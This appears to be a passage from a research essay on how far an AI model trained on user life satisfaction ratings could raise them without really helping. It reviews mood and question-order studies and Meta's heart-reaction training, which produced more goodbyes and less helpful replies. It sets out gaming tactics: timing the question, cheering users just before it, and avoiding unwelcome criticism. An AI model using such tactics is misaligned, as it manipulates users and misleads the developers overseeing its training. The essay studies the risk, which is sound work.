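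Simonsohn considers three reasons why the surveys might have missed a real effect. The first is that Schwarz and Clore chose unusual days, whereas the surveys covered the whole year. But the low ratings came from rainy days in the middle of a rainy spell, which are common, and Lucas and Lawless found nothing special about unusual days either. The second is that earlier questions in a long survey had already dispelled the mood. Simonsohn replies that the students had also been making judgments for hours before the phone call. The third is that a national sample is more varied than a group of students, which could hide a small effect. But the Australian ratings varied slightly less than the students', with a standard deviation of 1.52, and the analysis compared each person's ratings over time.

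Schwarz objected in a 2013 email to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about people mistaking the source of their mood, not about weather or life satisfaction, and that the later studies hadn't measured mood. This is a fair point about what the later studies can prove. In the phone experiment, rain lowered mood by about 1.4 standard deviations, as much as the sad induction in the more recent laboratory study. Simonsohn cites evidence that rain usually has a tiny effect on mood. If so, most people in the surveys had no unusual mood whose source they could mistake, and the surveys are much better evidence about weather than about mood. Simonsohn concludes that the theory could still be right. The stronger evidence against large mood effects comes from Yap and colleagues, whose experiments were designed to change mood.

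### When mood should count

In their 2003 account, written before the large replications, Schwarz and Clore argued that people treat whatever comes to mind as relevant until something makes them doubt it, so mood need not affect every answer. People are especially likely to treat a mood as relevant because they seldom notice where it came from. They are less likely to confuse an emotion such as anger with how their whole life is going, because they are angry about something in particular. Anger may influence other judgments most after it fades and leaves an irritable mood with no obvious cause.

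On this account, a mood experiment can fail if participants realise that the sad film they just watched is why they feel low, because they will then discount the feeling. The original studies used cover stories to prevent this, presenting the life satisfaction question as part of a separate task. A replication with a less convincing story might underestimate the effect. But to explain the drop in the effect from more than 1 to .15, this would have to have happened in most of the nine studies, including those that copied the earlier procedures.

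The theory's prediction is unclear for someone who has just enjoyed a conversation with an assistant. They can easily identify the source of their good mood, so they should discount the mood when rating their life. In the 1983 experiments, though, people in a good mood gave equally high ratings whether or not they had another explanation for it. By an evening follow-up, the user could also still be in a good mood but no longer be thinking about the lunchtime conversation that caused it.

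### What the previous question brings to mind

Question order changes what people think about without necessarily changing how they feel. Schwarz and Strack describe an experiment in which marital satisfaction correlated at .32 with life satisfaction when the general question came first, but at .67 when people had just rated their marriage. The correlation was only .46 when they had also just rated their job and leisure, which gave them more to think about. In another experiment, the correlation between how often students went on dates and their life satisfaction rose from −.12 to .66 when the dating question came first.

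The effect disappeared when the interviewer introduced the two questions together as questions about the person's wellbeing, with correlations of .18 for marriage and .15 for dating. In conversation, people try not to repeat themselves, so someone who has just described their marriage may take the next question to be about the rest of their life. When researchers asked explicitly about life "aside from your marriage", the correlation was similar, at .20.

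Thinking about marriage should raise the ratings of the happily married and lower those of the unhappily married, so the correlation can rise without the average rising. If the correlations of .32 and .67 are correct, a person whose marital satisfaction is one standard deviation above average would on average rate their life 0.35 standard deviations higher after the marriage question, or 0.7 of a point, and someone equally far below average would rate it 0.7 lower. An assistant that knew which users were happily married could raise the average by bringing up marriage only with them.

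Those figures are probably far too high. Schimmack and Oishi ran several larger studies of question order in 2005 and could not reproduce the large differences. They also did a meta-analysis of the existing studies, and Lucas reports that most of those studies showed only small differences between the two orders. Schimmack and Oishi thought small differences were to be expected, because most people think of their health or marriage anyway when they judge their lives, so an earlier question adds little. A question about something they wouldn't otherwise think of, such as local buses, also has little effect, because the topic doesn't seem relevant to their lives.

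Schwarz and Strack had already accepted the first part of this argument. They wrote that question order should matter only for information that isn't chronically accessible, and less for people preoccupied with a current concern. The disagreement is mainly about how much the previous question can still influence answers, since the larger studies suggest far less influence than the original ones did, and very little overall.

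Political questions are an exception. In a large Gallup survey that the economist Angus Deaton analysed in 2012, people who answered questions about politics before rating their lives gave moderately lower ratings than people who weren't asked about politics. This is hard to reconcile with Schimmack and Oishi's argument, since politics would seem to have little to do with most people's own lives. The questions may have put people in a bad mood or reminded them of problems in their country, but Lucas notes that nobody has established why the ratings were lower.

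The political questions no longer lowered the rating when the interviewer followed them with a question that turned attention back to the person's own life before asking for the rating. A developer could put a similar buffer question before each follow-up. It would probably help against a topic that came up by chance, but it may do less after an assistant has spent an hour discussing the user's own life, because the buffer would return the user to the same subject.

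### The effects side by side

The table below lists the experiments and surveys. The d values for the 1983 studies are calculated from their published statistics. For the replications, the effect in points is based on an assumed standard deviation of 2 on the 0–10 scale.

| What differed at the moment of answering | Sample | Effect in d | Effect in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad memory, 1983 | 61 students | About 1.6 | 3.1 (scale of 1–11) |
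| Sunny or rainy day, weather not mentioned, 1983 | 28 of the 84 people phoned | About 1.0 | 1.7 (scale of 1–10) |
| Casual remark about the weather on a rainy day, 1983 | 28 of the 84 people phoned | About 1.1 | 1.9 (scale of 1–10) |
| Mood inductions, Yap and colleagues | 2,046 people in nine studies | About 0.15 | About 0.3 |
| Weather in the US, Lucas and Lawless | Almost a million people | None found | None found |
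| Weather in Australia, Feddersen and colleagues | About 90,000 observations | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Question order, Schimmack and Oishi | Several larger studies and a meta-analysis | Small change in correlations | Direction depends on the person |
| Political questions first, Deaton | Large Gallup survey | Moderate drop, none after a buffer question | Moderate drop, none after a buffer question |

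The best estimate for the effect of a passing mood is .15. This may still overstate the effect of cheering someone up, because many mood experiments compare happy people with sad people, and part of the difference comes from the sad group's ratings falling.

The experiments in the table were also brief and impersonal. The students in the soundproof room had 20 minutes to describe their event, which is long by the standards of this research, and the remark about the weather took a few seconds. The experimenters were strangers who knew nothing about the participants and followed the same script with everyone. The researchers were testing a theory, so they had no reason to keep adjusting the script to get the highest possible ratings.

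A user may have talked to an assistant for months about her job, her sister and her worries about money. The assistant could choose which of these to bring up before a follow-up question. She may also care what the assistant thinks of her, or not want to disappoint it. Schwarz and Strack note that people often give higher ratings in front of others to make a good impression. None of the experiments in the table tested whether people do the same for an assistant they know well.

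## Does a small occasion-specific share limit what an assistant could do?

Researchers have traced about a tenth of the variance in life satisfaction ratings to the occasion of answering, and about 38% of the variance fails to repeat within an hour. These figures suggest an argument that an assistant could gain little from the moment in which users answer:

1. People already answer in many moods and settings. Some have just had good news, some are tired, and some have been talking about their marriage.
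2. If these circumstances strongly affected ratings, the same person's ratings would vary a lot between occasions.
3. Ratings vary only modestly for this reason.
4. An assistant that changes the circumstances of answering therefore has little to gain.

The argument works well for ordinary circumstances. From January 2008 to the end of 2010, Gallup phoned about 1,000 American adults a day and asked them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Deaton, in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, found that people felt more enjoyment and less stress at weekends, but the average ladder score was practically the same every day of the week. He thinks the ladder may be less sensitive to mood than a life satisfaction question, because the word "satisfaction" invites people to answer from how they feel. Life satisfaction ratings might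 therefore vary a little more over the week.

Shares of variance are a poor guide to how far the average answer would move if the circumstances of answering changed. A developer who trains an assistant on the answers needs to know that, whereas a survey researcher mainly wants to know how much ordinary circumstances distort the answers.

### From shares of variance to scale points

Variance is in squared units, so a small share of it can correspond to a noticeable movement on the scale. To convert a share into points, we multiply the standard deviation of the ratings by the square root of the share. The earlier examples used a standard deviation of 2 points. In the German panel, the standard deviation fell from 2.06 in 1984 to 1.79 in 1990. Friehe and Pfeifer (2025), in *Unemployment’s Life-Satisfaction Cost and Loneliness*, report 1.60 for the same panel in 2013 and 2017, but only for people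 aged 18 to 65 who had a job or were registered as unemployed. The table uses 1.8, which is near the middle of these values, and gives the results for 1.6 as a check.

| | Size | Points if the standard deviation is 1.8 | Points if it is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion component | 10% of the variance | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Everything that does not repeat within an hour | 38% of the variance | 1.11 | 0.99 |
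| Effect of a passing mood in experiments | d = .15 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The 0.57 and 1.11 are standard deviations, which describe how far an occasion typically moves one person's rating up or down. Across many people, these movements cancel out. The 0.27 is a difference between the averages of two groups, one in a better mood than the other, so it doesn't cancel out.

An assistant could raise the average rating by making upward movements in the occasion component more common than downward ones. The simplest way would be to choose when to ask. If the occasion component is normally distributed, it adds an average of 0.85 points on the best sixth of occasions. An assistant that could recognise those occasions, and had the question sent only then, would raise the average rating by that amount without changing anyone's life or mood.

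No assistant could perfectly recognise the moments when a user would give a higher rating, partly because some of the occasion component may just be remembered answers. But a guess that correlated at only .3 with the occasion component would still add 0.26 points, about as much as the mood effect. A developer can stop the assistant from choosing when to ask by fixing the schedule in advance, though users might still put off answering until they feel like it.

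### Contexts that people seldom meet

The second step of the argument holds only for circumstances that are common. Suppose a context raises ratings by b points and is present on a share p of occasions. It raises the average by b × p. Ratings given in that context are b × (1 − p) above the new average and the others are b × p below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by how often they occur gives the context's contribution to the variance:

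variance from the context = b² × p × (1 − p)

The table shows the result for a context that raises ratings by one full point, when the total variance is 1.8², or 3.24.

| How often the context occurs | Rise in the average rating | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% |
| On 1 occasion in 100 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| On 1 occasion in 10 | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| On half of occasions | 0.50 | 7.7% |
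| On every occasion | 1.00 | 0% |

A context that can raise a rating by a full point therefore adds almost nothing to the variance while it is rare, and nothing before anyone has experienced it. The panels provide little evidence about such contexts, because hardly any participants can have come to the interview straight from a conversation with someone who knew their worries in detail and had learned from thousands of earlier conversations what tends to raise the answer. An assistant could have such a conversation with every user just before they answer. We can't tell from the variance shares whether this would have a large effect.

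A small occasion-specific share does set a loose limit on how far common contexts can shift ratings. If a context were present on half of all occasions and caused all of the occasion-specific variance, and that variance were 10% of the total, the context would shift ratings by 1.14 points. A larger shift would produce more variance than researchers have found. For a context present on one occasion in ten, the limit is 1.9 points. Many contexts contribute to this variance, so the effect of any one of them is almost certainly well below these limits.

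### A rise that everyone shares

An influence that raises every rating by the same amount, however large, adds no variance and leaves the retest correlation unchanged, as in the example of the five people.

Gallup had this problem in its daily poll, but with a fall in scores instead of a rise. By the spring of 2009, ladder scores suggested that Americans had more than recovered from the financial crisis, although unemployment was still rising. The largest single jump came on 6 April 2009. Deaton calculated that income per person would have had to more than double to produce it. The day's main events, which included a speech on the US defence budget and a country music award, did not obviously explain it. He traced the largest changes in the series to changes in the order of the questions.

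Gallup had been asking political questions before the ladder question. To measure their effect, it randomly gave the political questions to half of a group of 1,000 respondents, and hearing them lowered the average rating by 0.67 of a rung. Deaton writes that this "dwarfs" the effect of the worst of the crisis. While everyone heard the same questions in the same order, comparing respondents could not reveal the problem. It showed up only because the average moved when Gallup changed the questionnaire.

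This is a real context effect in a large survey, and it is more than twice the 0.27 points from the mood experiments. But it lowered ratings, and an assistant's goal would be to raise them. An assistant could prevent some of this loss by steering users away from politics before the follow-up question, but only with users who would otherwise have discussed it. Nobody has found a survey question that raises everyone's rating by a similar amount.

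Average height, for example, rose a lot even though most of the differences in height between people came from their genes, which hardly changed. *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts* (Jelenkovic, Hur and colleagues, 2016) pooled data on 143,390 pairs of twins from 20 countries. Among European men born between 1886 and 1909, the average height was 171.5 cm, and heritability, the share of the variance in height that comes from genetic differences between people, was .78. Among those born in the 1970s, the average was 180.7 cm and heritability was .81.

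Average height rose by 9.2 cm, about three times the standard deviation associated with non-genetic differences. In the oldest group, height had a standard deviation of 6.27 cm, and the 22% of the variance that was not genetic corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.9 cm. Someone who applied the argument about ratings to height would have predicted little growth. Jelenkovic and colleagues think the general increase in height over the century probably reflects better living standards. Conditions that few people had enjoyed in 1900 became normal, and they made nearly everyone taller.

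The height comparison shows that the size of a variance share is no guide to how far an average can move. It doesn't show whether ratings are as easy to raise as height, since better food acted on growing bodies for two decades and an exploit would act on an answer for a few minutes. The 9.2 cm is also not a precise measure of growth in any one population, because the mix of countries in the European data changed over time.

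An exploit that worked on only some users would be nearly as hard to detect with the usual statistics. Suppose it added 0.27 points to the second rating of half of all users, chosen at random. It would account for about 0.6% of the variance in the second ratings and lower a retest correlation of .550 to .548.

### How many ratings training would need

An effect of 0.27 points is too small to notice in any one user, whose rating may change by a point or more for other reasons. It is easy to detect across many users. Suppose a developer compares two groups of n users who each give one rating. In units of the standard deviation, chance typically moves the difference between their averages by √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times as large as this. Solving for n gives:

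n = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = .15 takes about 700 ratings in each group, and detecting one a third as large takes about 6,300. A developer with a million monthly ratings, split into two equal groups, could detect a difference of a hundredth of a point.

The more stable people's ratings are, the easier it is to detect a small push. If the developer already has an earlier rating from each user, and the two ratings correlate at .6, the earlier one predicts 36% of the variance in the later one. Removing that variance reduces the number of users needed from about 700 to about 450. Stability is supposed to limit what an assistant could do, but it reduces the noise in a developer's training process.

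A developer could also use the same ratings to test 100 features of the assistant's manner, such as whether it mentioned the user's family, by varying each one independently. Running 100 tests requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but the usual correction raises the required group size only from about 700 to about 1,700.

In training, each rating slightly strengthens or weakens the behaviour that came before it. A small real effect on ratings adds up because it is always in the same direction, while random noise tends to cancel out. With enough ratings, a behaviour with a weak effect can therefore become more common even if no one has tested whether that effect is statistically significant.

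The calculation assumes that the behaviour differs clearly between the two groups. But a monthly rating follows dozens of conversations, which makes it hard to identify the behaviour that affected it. This credit-assignment problem could prevent training from finding weak effects at all, though it makes real help harder to learn than an exploit. If an assistant suggests joining a choir and the user's evenings improve six weeks later, hundreds of unrelated replies come between the suggestion and the better rating. A warm remark just before the follow-up question has no such gap, and many training methods give more credit to recent actions.

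### Helping some users or cheering up all of them

Job loss, one of the most studied life changes, gives a sense of how large 0.27 or 0.57 points is. In the data that Friehe and Pfeifer used, employed people rated their lives 7.43 on average and unemployed people 6.18, a gap of 1.25 points. Some of the gap had other causes, such as unemployed people being less healthy and having fewer friends. Among people who were similar in health, income, education, personality and several other respects, the gap was 0.64 points. People whose employer had laid them off since the start of the previous year were 0.35 points less satisfied than others, though some of them had presumably found new work.

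These comparisons are between different people, so they can't prove that unemployment caused the difference, but a similar pattern appears when the same people are followed over time. IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* describes 3,053 Germans who were unemployed in one survey year and had jobs throughout the four years before and after it. Their average satisfaction began to decline a little beforehand, fell most in the year of unemployment, and then partly recovered over the next four years.

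Nearly half of the people who became unemployed reported no drop in satisfaction, but this may partly be noise. Even if unemployment lowered everyone's true satisfaction by one point, roughly four in ten would still give a rating no lower than the year before, because ratings ordinarily fluctuate. For the same reason, a developer could not tell from a single user's ratings whether an exploit had raised them.

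We can make a similar comparison for loneliness, which is relevant to the user in the first section who had moved to a new city and found a choir. Among Friehe and Pfeifer's participants, those who said they seldom felt isolated from others were about 0.58 points more satisfied than otherwise similar people who said they often did.

| What differs | Points on the 0–10 scale |
|---|---|
| Better or worse passing mood, in experiments | 0.27 |
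| Laid off since the start of the previous year, or not | 0.35 |
| One standard deviation of a 10% occasion component | 0.57 |
| Seldom or often feeling isolated, among similar people | 0.58 |
| Employed or unemployed, among similar people | 0.64 |
| Employed or unemployed, without adjustment | 1.25 |

Finding work or company matters more to someone who lacks it than a good mood does, and it raises their rating more. Training would favour helping these users if the help always succeeded, but it often fails. If finding work raises an unemployed user's rating by 0.64 points, an assistant's job coaching has to succeed for 42% of unemployed users to earn as much reward as a good mood that raises every rating by 0.27 points. Even with the unadjusted gap of 1.25 points, it has to succeed for 22%. An assistant is unlikely to get that many of its unemployed users into work.

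This kind of help compares even less well when averaged across all users, because most people don't need it. About 7% of people in Friehe and Pfeifer's data were unemployed. If an assistant found work for all of them, the whole group's average rating would rise by about 0.04 points, or 0.09 using the unadjusted gap. Cheering everyone up just before they answered would raise it by 0.27.

The 0.27 figure may be too high for this purpose, since part of it probably comes from sad people's ratings falling. But even half of it would exceed the gain from ending unemployment among all users. An assistant could also help people in many other ways, such as with sleep, debts or relationships, and these gains would add up. The comparison shows only that training could reinforce an exploit worth a quarter of a point instead of real help.

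Helping a user and cheering him up often go together, and an assistant could learn to do both, but some help is unpleasant. A user who has been out of work for months may need to hear that his applications are too vague, and he may feel worse that evening for hearing it. If the follow-up question arrives the same evening, training would tend to make the assistant less likely to offer such criticism, even if the criticism would have led to a job by the summer.

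### What training on "love" reactions picked up

Meta has tested on real users whether training finds small influences on a rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, its researchers used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a model on a million examples to predict these "love" reactions, then trained three versions of the assistant. All three learned from scores for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted love was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

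The researchers then tested each version on at least a million live prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. Hearts are so rare that the moderate version's gain was only about one extra heart per 10,000 replies, but the test was large enough to detect it (p = .03). Most of the visible change was in tone, with more cheerful replies and more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

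Training also made the assistants say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline version to 2.0% in the moderate one and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in reply to gibberish, and kept doing so turn after turn.

In the data used to train the predictor, a reply containing "bye" was only twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. Replies with hearts made up 10% of these data because the researchers had included extra ones. If "bye" was as common there as in the baseline version, it accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance in hearts. Anyone who assumes that a small share of variance means a small effect would have ignored the word. The predictor still learned the association, because even one this weak is consistent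 enough to learn from a million examples.

The goodbyes probably contributed little to the extra hearts. Even if each added "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, the added goodbyes would explain about 7% of the aggressive version's gain. They may explain less, since users tend to leave a heart when they are ending a conversation happily, and would have done so whatever the assistant replied. The assistant had learned to say something that accompanied hearts but didn't necessarily cause them. Training on life satisfaction ratings could likewise give an assistant habits that neither help its users nor raise their ratings.

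The researchers had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to a longer-term outcome. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This link existed before anyone trained an assistant to earn hearts, but the assistant still found a shortcut. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

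The shortcut was also easy to miss at first. The researchers reported no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, although it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. They found the pattern because goodbyes are easy to count. An assistant's habit of mentioning a user's grandchildren shortly before a follow-up question would be much harder to spot.

Hearts are easier to learn from than life satisfaction ratings because each heart belongs to a particular reply and comes within moments of it. The researchers warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from what the assistant wrote. An assistant trained on monthly ratings might therefore fail to learn small exploits that one trained on hearts would learn. It would then probably also fail to learn most kinds of real help, so the developer would have little reason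 to train on the ratings.

### The limits that remain

The first three of the argument's four steps are roughly right about ordinary life. Most common circumstances have modest effects on people's ratings, so an assistant that could only choose among those circumstances would also have modest effects, though it could still raise ratings by a few tenths of a point. The fourth step fails because it infers how far an assistant could shift ratings from how much they differ now.

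The mood experiments are better evidence on that question because they changed the circumstances and measured the result. Based on their results, simply putting users in a good mood is unlikely to raise the average by a full point. But this limit applies only to brief methods used the same way on everyone, not to the methods of an assistant that knows its users.

The top of the scale is the only limit that doesn't depend on which methods an assistant uses. The average rating in Friehe and Pfeifer's data was 7.34, so it could rise by at most 2.66 points, even if every user answered 10. The maximum rise is 2.57 points for employed people and 3.82 for unemployed people. The overall maximum of 2.66 points is about ten times the effect of a passing mood, so an assistant could raise ratings a great deal before reaching it.

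The limit also applies to real help. If an exploit moves a user's rating from 9 to 10 and her life then improves, her rating can't rise any further. The better an exploit works, the fewer real improvements the developer can see in the ratings.

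## Would a raised rating fall back after the conversation?

If an assistant cheers a user up just before she rates her life, the effect of that conversation will probably fade. Her next rating may still be high, because the assistant can cheer her up again. Whether a developer sees the rating fall depends on how quickly the effect fades and how often the assistant cheers her up.

### One push or many

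Suppose a push from the assistant raises the user's next rating by δ points, and a share ρ of that rise carries over from each rating to the next. If the assistant pushes only once, the user's ratings will be too high by δ, then δρ, then δρ², and so on.

If the assistant pushes before every rating, each rating contains the new push plus what is left of the earlier ones:

δ + δρ + δρ² + …

The total grows by less each time. It stops growing at the level L where a new push only replaces what has faded since the last rating. At that point L = δ + ρL, and solving for L gives:

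L = δ / (1 − ρ)

The table sets δ to 0.27 points, the experimental mood effect, and shows how far each rating is above what it would have been without the push.

| | One push, ρ = .1 | One push, ρ = .5 | Push before every rating, ρ = .1 | Push before every rating, ρ = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Second rating | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Third rating | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
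| Fourth rating | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| After many ratings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

If the assistant renews an exploit before each rating, the effect never appears to fade. The ratings rise and stay higher, as they would if the user's life had lastingly improved.

Rewarding the change since the last rating, instead of the rating itself, doesn't remove the incentive to push. With ρ = .5, repeated pushes would produce changes of 0.27, 0.14, 0.07 and eventually zero. But if the assistant skipped a push after the ratings had settled, the next rating would drop from 0.54 to 0.27 points above baseline. Training based only on the next rating would still favour the push by the full 0.27 points.

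The value of ρ depends on the time between pushes, and many users talk to an assistant far more often than a developer would ask them to rate their lives. If the effect of a conversation halved every week, 91% of it would be left after a day and 5% after a month. With a push every day, the formula then gives a level of about 2.9 points, more than ten times the single push. That is more than the 2.66 points by which the average German rating could rise, so either pushes fade faster than this or they don't simply add up. Someone who is already cheerful from yesterday's conversation probably has less room to be cheered up today.

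### How long a good mood lasts

Researchers who put people in a good or bad mood usually assume the mood will last until the end of the experiment. They know little about how such moods develop over time, according to *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*, and there seems to be no meta-analysis of how long they last. The best available evidence comes from studies of ordinary moods.

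Among the Croatian students, positive emotions hardly predicted satisfaction a few hours later. If a conversation's effect faded that fast, it would not be measurable by the next day. However, the students were rating satisfaction with themselves, which probably changes faster than satisfaction with life. The Canadian diary data suggested that some influences on life satisfaction last all day. A lunchtime conversation could therefore affect a rating that evening, but a good mood alone is unlikely to affect one a month later.

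The German six-week study gives a ρ of about .4 for slower influences, because the correlation between the error terms for life satisfaction and for satisfaction with parts of life fell from .18 to .07 over the six weeks (.07 / .18). This estimate is very uncertain, and it also reflects real events that outlast a mood, such as a long illness.

### Wellbeing exercises after the first week

In 2005, Martin Seligman and three colleagues reported an internet trial of exercises meant to make people happier. Each group did a different exercise for one week. People who each day wrote down three things that had gone well were happier than a comparison group at one month and still were at six months. People who wrote and delivered a letter of thanks had a larger rise in happiness at first than the first group, but by three months they were no happier than the comparison group.

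The exercise with the lasting effect was easy to repeat, and people who kept doing it after the week benefited most. Some of the six-month effect may therefore come from the small effects of repeating it. But people who felt better may also have been more willing to continue, so the trial can't show how much the repetition contributed.

The comparison group had written about early memories of any kind. When Myriam Mongrain and Tracy Anselmo-Matthews repeated the trial in 2012, they added a group who wrote about positive early memories. This group's happiness also rose and stayed higher, by about as much as in the groups that did the exercises. Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews suggested that all these tasks work by bringing positive information about oneself to mind. An assistant that talks warmly about what is going well would do much the same.

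Both trials measured happiness with a questionnaire about pleasure, engagement and meaning in the past week. That is closer to life satisfaction than a mood scale is, but an increase in ratings of life as a whole could fade at a different speed.

In a 2021 trial by Christian Krekel and colleagues, volunteers ran an eight-week course on living well for groups in their local communities. Participants' life satisfaction rose, and the gain appeared to last for at least two months after the course. But the course brought people together every week and encouraged them to change how they lived, so the result is probably better evidence of how long real help lasts than of how long a rating would stay up if an assistant raised it only through the moment of answering.

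### Two to three weeks after one conversation

The closest test of how one conversation with an AI assistant affects wellbeing over time is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults each talked with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest. Participants answered wellbeing questionnaires just before and just after the conversation, and about 95% took part in a follow-up two to three weeks later.

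Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored roughly 0.09 standard deviations lower on wellbeing than those who had talked about a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that talking about hobbies gave people a temporary boost, and that wellbeing returned roughly to its starting level whatever they had discussed.

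The push seems to fade, but we can't tell from the trial how fast. The 95% interval for the difference at follow-up runs from 0.07 in favour of the hobby group to 0.04 in favour of the others. If the initial difference was 0.09, anything from none to almost four-fifths of it could have remained. In the formula, a ρ of .8 would let repeated pushes build up to five times the size of one. The trial also had no group without a conversation, so some of the initial rise could have come from answering the same questions twice in one sitting.

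The outcome was a single score that combined 90 questions about depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, mood, work and social life. The questionnaires included wellbeing questions from the UK's Office for National Statistics, whose standard set of four contains one on life satisfaction. Luettgau and colleagues report only the combined score, so we can't tell what happened to life satisfaction ratings, though their data may show it.

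One small difference did last. The researchers had given some versions of the model the participants' background details and questionnaire answers. At the follow-up, people who had received this personalised advice scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing than people whose advice was not personalised. They had also followed the advice slightly more often (78% against 74%). But they were no better off than the hobby group, who had a casual chat. Personalisation probably only offset the negative effect of talking about a problem.

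About three-quarters of the people who discussed a problem said they had acted on the advice, so the conversations seem to have changed what many of them did. But a few weeks later, their wellbeing was no higher than the hobby group's. Even an assistant that tries to help can therefore fail to produce a lasting rise, so a fall in ratings doesn't prove that the earlier rise came from an exploit.

### Weeks of repeated use

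Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens when the conversations continue. They adjusted the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

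At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People had become used to the warmth and had begun to like the cold versions more. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

If people get used to a push, δ shrinks and the rating can fall even though the assistant keeps pushing. If the mood effect of 0.27 points shrank by the same 62% as the advantage in engagement, it would drop to about 0.10, and with ρ = .1 the level would fall from 0.30 to 0.11. This is only an illustration, because people in the trial were rating the AI, not their lives. The model versions also stayed the same during the trial, whereas continued training on ratings would reward the assistant for finding new approaches when old ones stopped working.

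In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) asked 1,284 new users of the mental health chatbot Ash the OECD life satisfaction question inside the app. The average rating rose from 4.96 to 5.46 over four weeks. Two of the four authors work for the company behind Ash, and a third received a stipend from it.

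The study had no control group, and a half-point rise is not surprising for people who start so low. They began 1.74 points below the international average of 6.7 that the study cites. Unusually low ratings tend to be closer to average the next time, because part of what made them low was temporary. If people had joined Ash purely because their rating was low that day, we would expect a rise of about 0.8 points (.45 × 1.74) without any help, given the six-week correlation of .55 among newcomers to the German panel. Most people probably turn to such an app after a longer bad period, so the expected rise without help should be smaller, but it could still account for much of the half-point.

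The app offered the question at the end of the first session, so users had already talked to Ash before they gave their starting rating. If a pleasant conversation raised both ratings equally, subtracting one from the other would cancel the effect. In the model, the rise from the first pushed rating to the settled level is only 0.03 points with ρ = .1, and 0.27 with ρ = .5. Such a before-and-after comparison would therefore miss most of an exploit that fades quickly.

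Users who opened the Ash app on more days were slightly more satisfied after four weeks, even after Van Swearingen and colleagues adjusted for their starting ratings. Ten extra days of use went with a rating about 0.27 points higher. The app may have helped them, it may have repeatedly pushed their ratings up, or people who were already recovering may have been more willing to keep using it. Users also reported leaving home on 5.10 days a week, up from 4.83 at the start. A good mood is less likely to distort a count of days than a rating of one's life, so some of the improvement was probably real, whatever caused it. Nobody asked the users again after they had stopped using Ash, so we can't tell whether their ratings fell back.

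A randomised trial of an AI wellbeing app for students, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), measured feelings instead of life satisfaction. The app had a favourable effect on positive feelings such as calm but no detectable effect on negative ones. Students used it three to four days a week on average, so this effect could have come from repeated small boosts.

### When people stop

If regular conversations with an assistant were keeping people's wellbeing higher, their wellbeing should drop when the conversations end. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty popular assistants.

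The two-week break had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or wider psychological wellbeing. It made them slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and they spent time with more people in person. This is some evidence that ordinary use was not raising their wellbeing. But 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant trained to raise life satisfaction ratings would probably talk with people about personal matters far more often.

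The reduction in loneliness did not fade when people could use AI again, and two weeks later it was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. Participants who had taken the long break said they were still using AI less, although the usage records that some of them shared did not show a significant difference. If the break changed their habits, the cause of the improvement may have continued after the experiment ended. Real help from an assistant could also last if it changes a user's habits, for example if the user joins a choir and keeps attending.

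No study appears to have measured how a life satisfaction rating decays after a conversation with an AI assistant. The UK advice trial had a suitable delay but reported a combined wellbeing score, while the Ash study measured life satisfaction but had no control group and no rating after use. To estimate ρ, researchers would need to randomise who has the conversation and collect ratings at several delays, such as an hour, a day, a week and a month. Ideally, they would ask different people at each delay, because someone who has already answered may remember their answer.

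### What could make a push last

A rating could stay high after the mood has gone. A user who said 8 after a cheerful conversation may say 8 again next month because she remembers the number, or because she has come to think of herself as an 8. Such habits may partly explain why experienced members of the German panel answered so consistently.

But memory also weakens each new push. Suppose a user's answer is halfway between her previous answer and her fresh judgement. A conversation that raises her fresh judgement by 0.27 points then raises her rating by only 0.135, and half of that remains at the next rating. If the assistant pushes before every rating, her ratings settle 0.135 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.27 points higher. So memory makes a push last longer, but repeated pushes can't raise her rating by more than one push raises her fresh judgement. The 0.54 in the table would require something other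 than memory to carry the effect forward.
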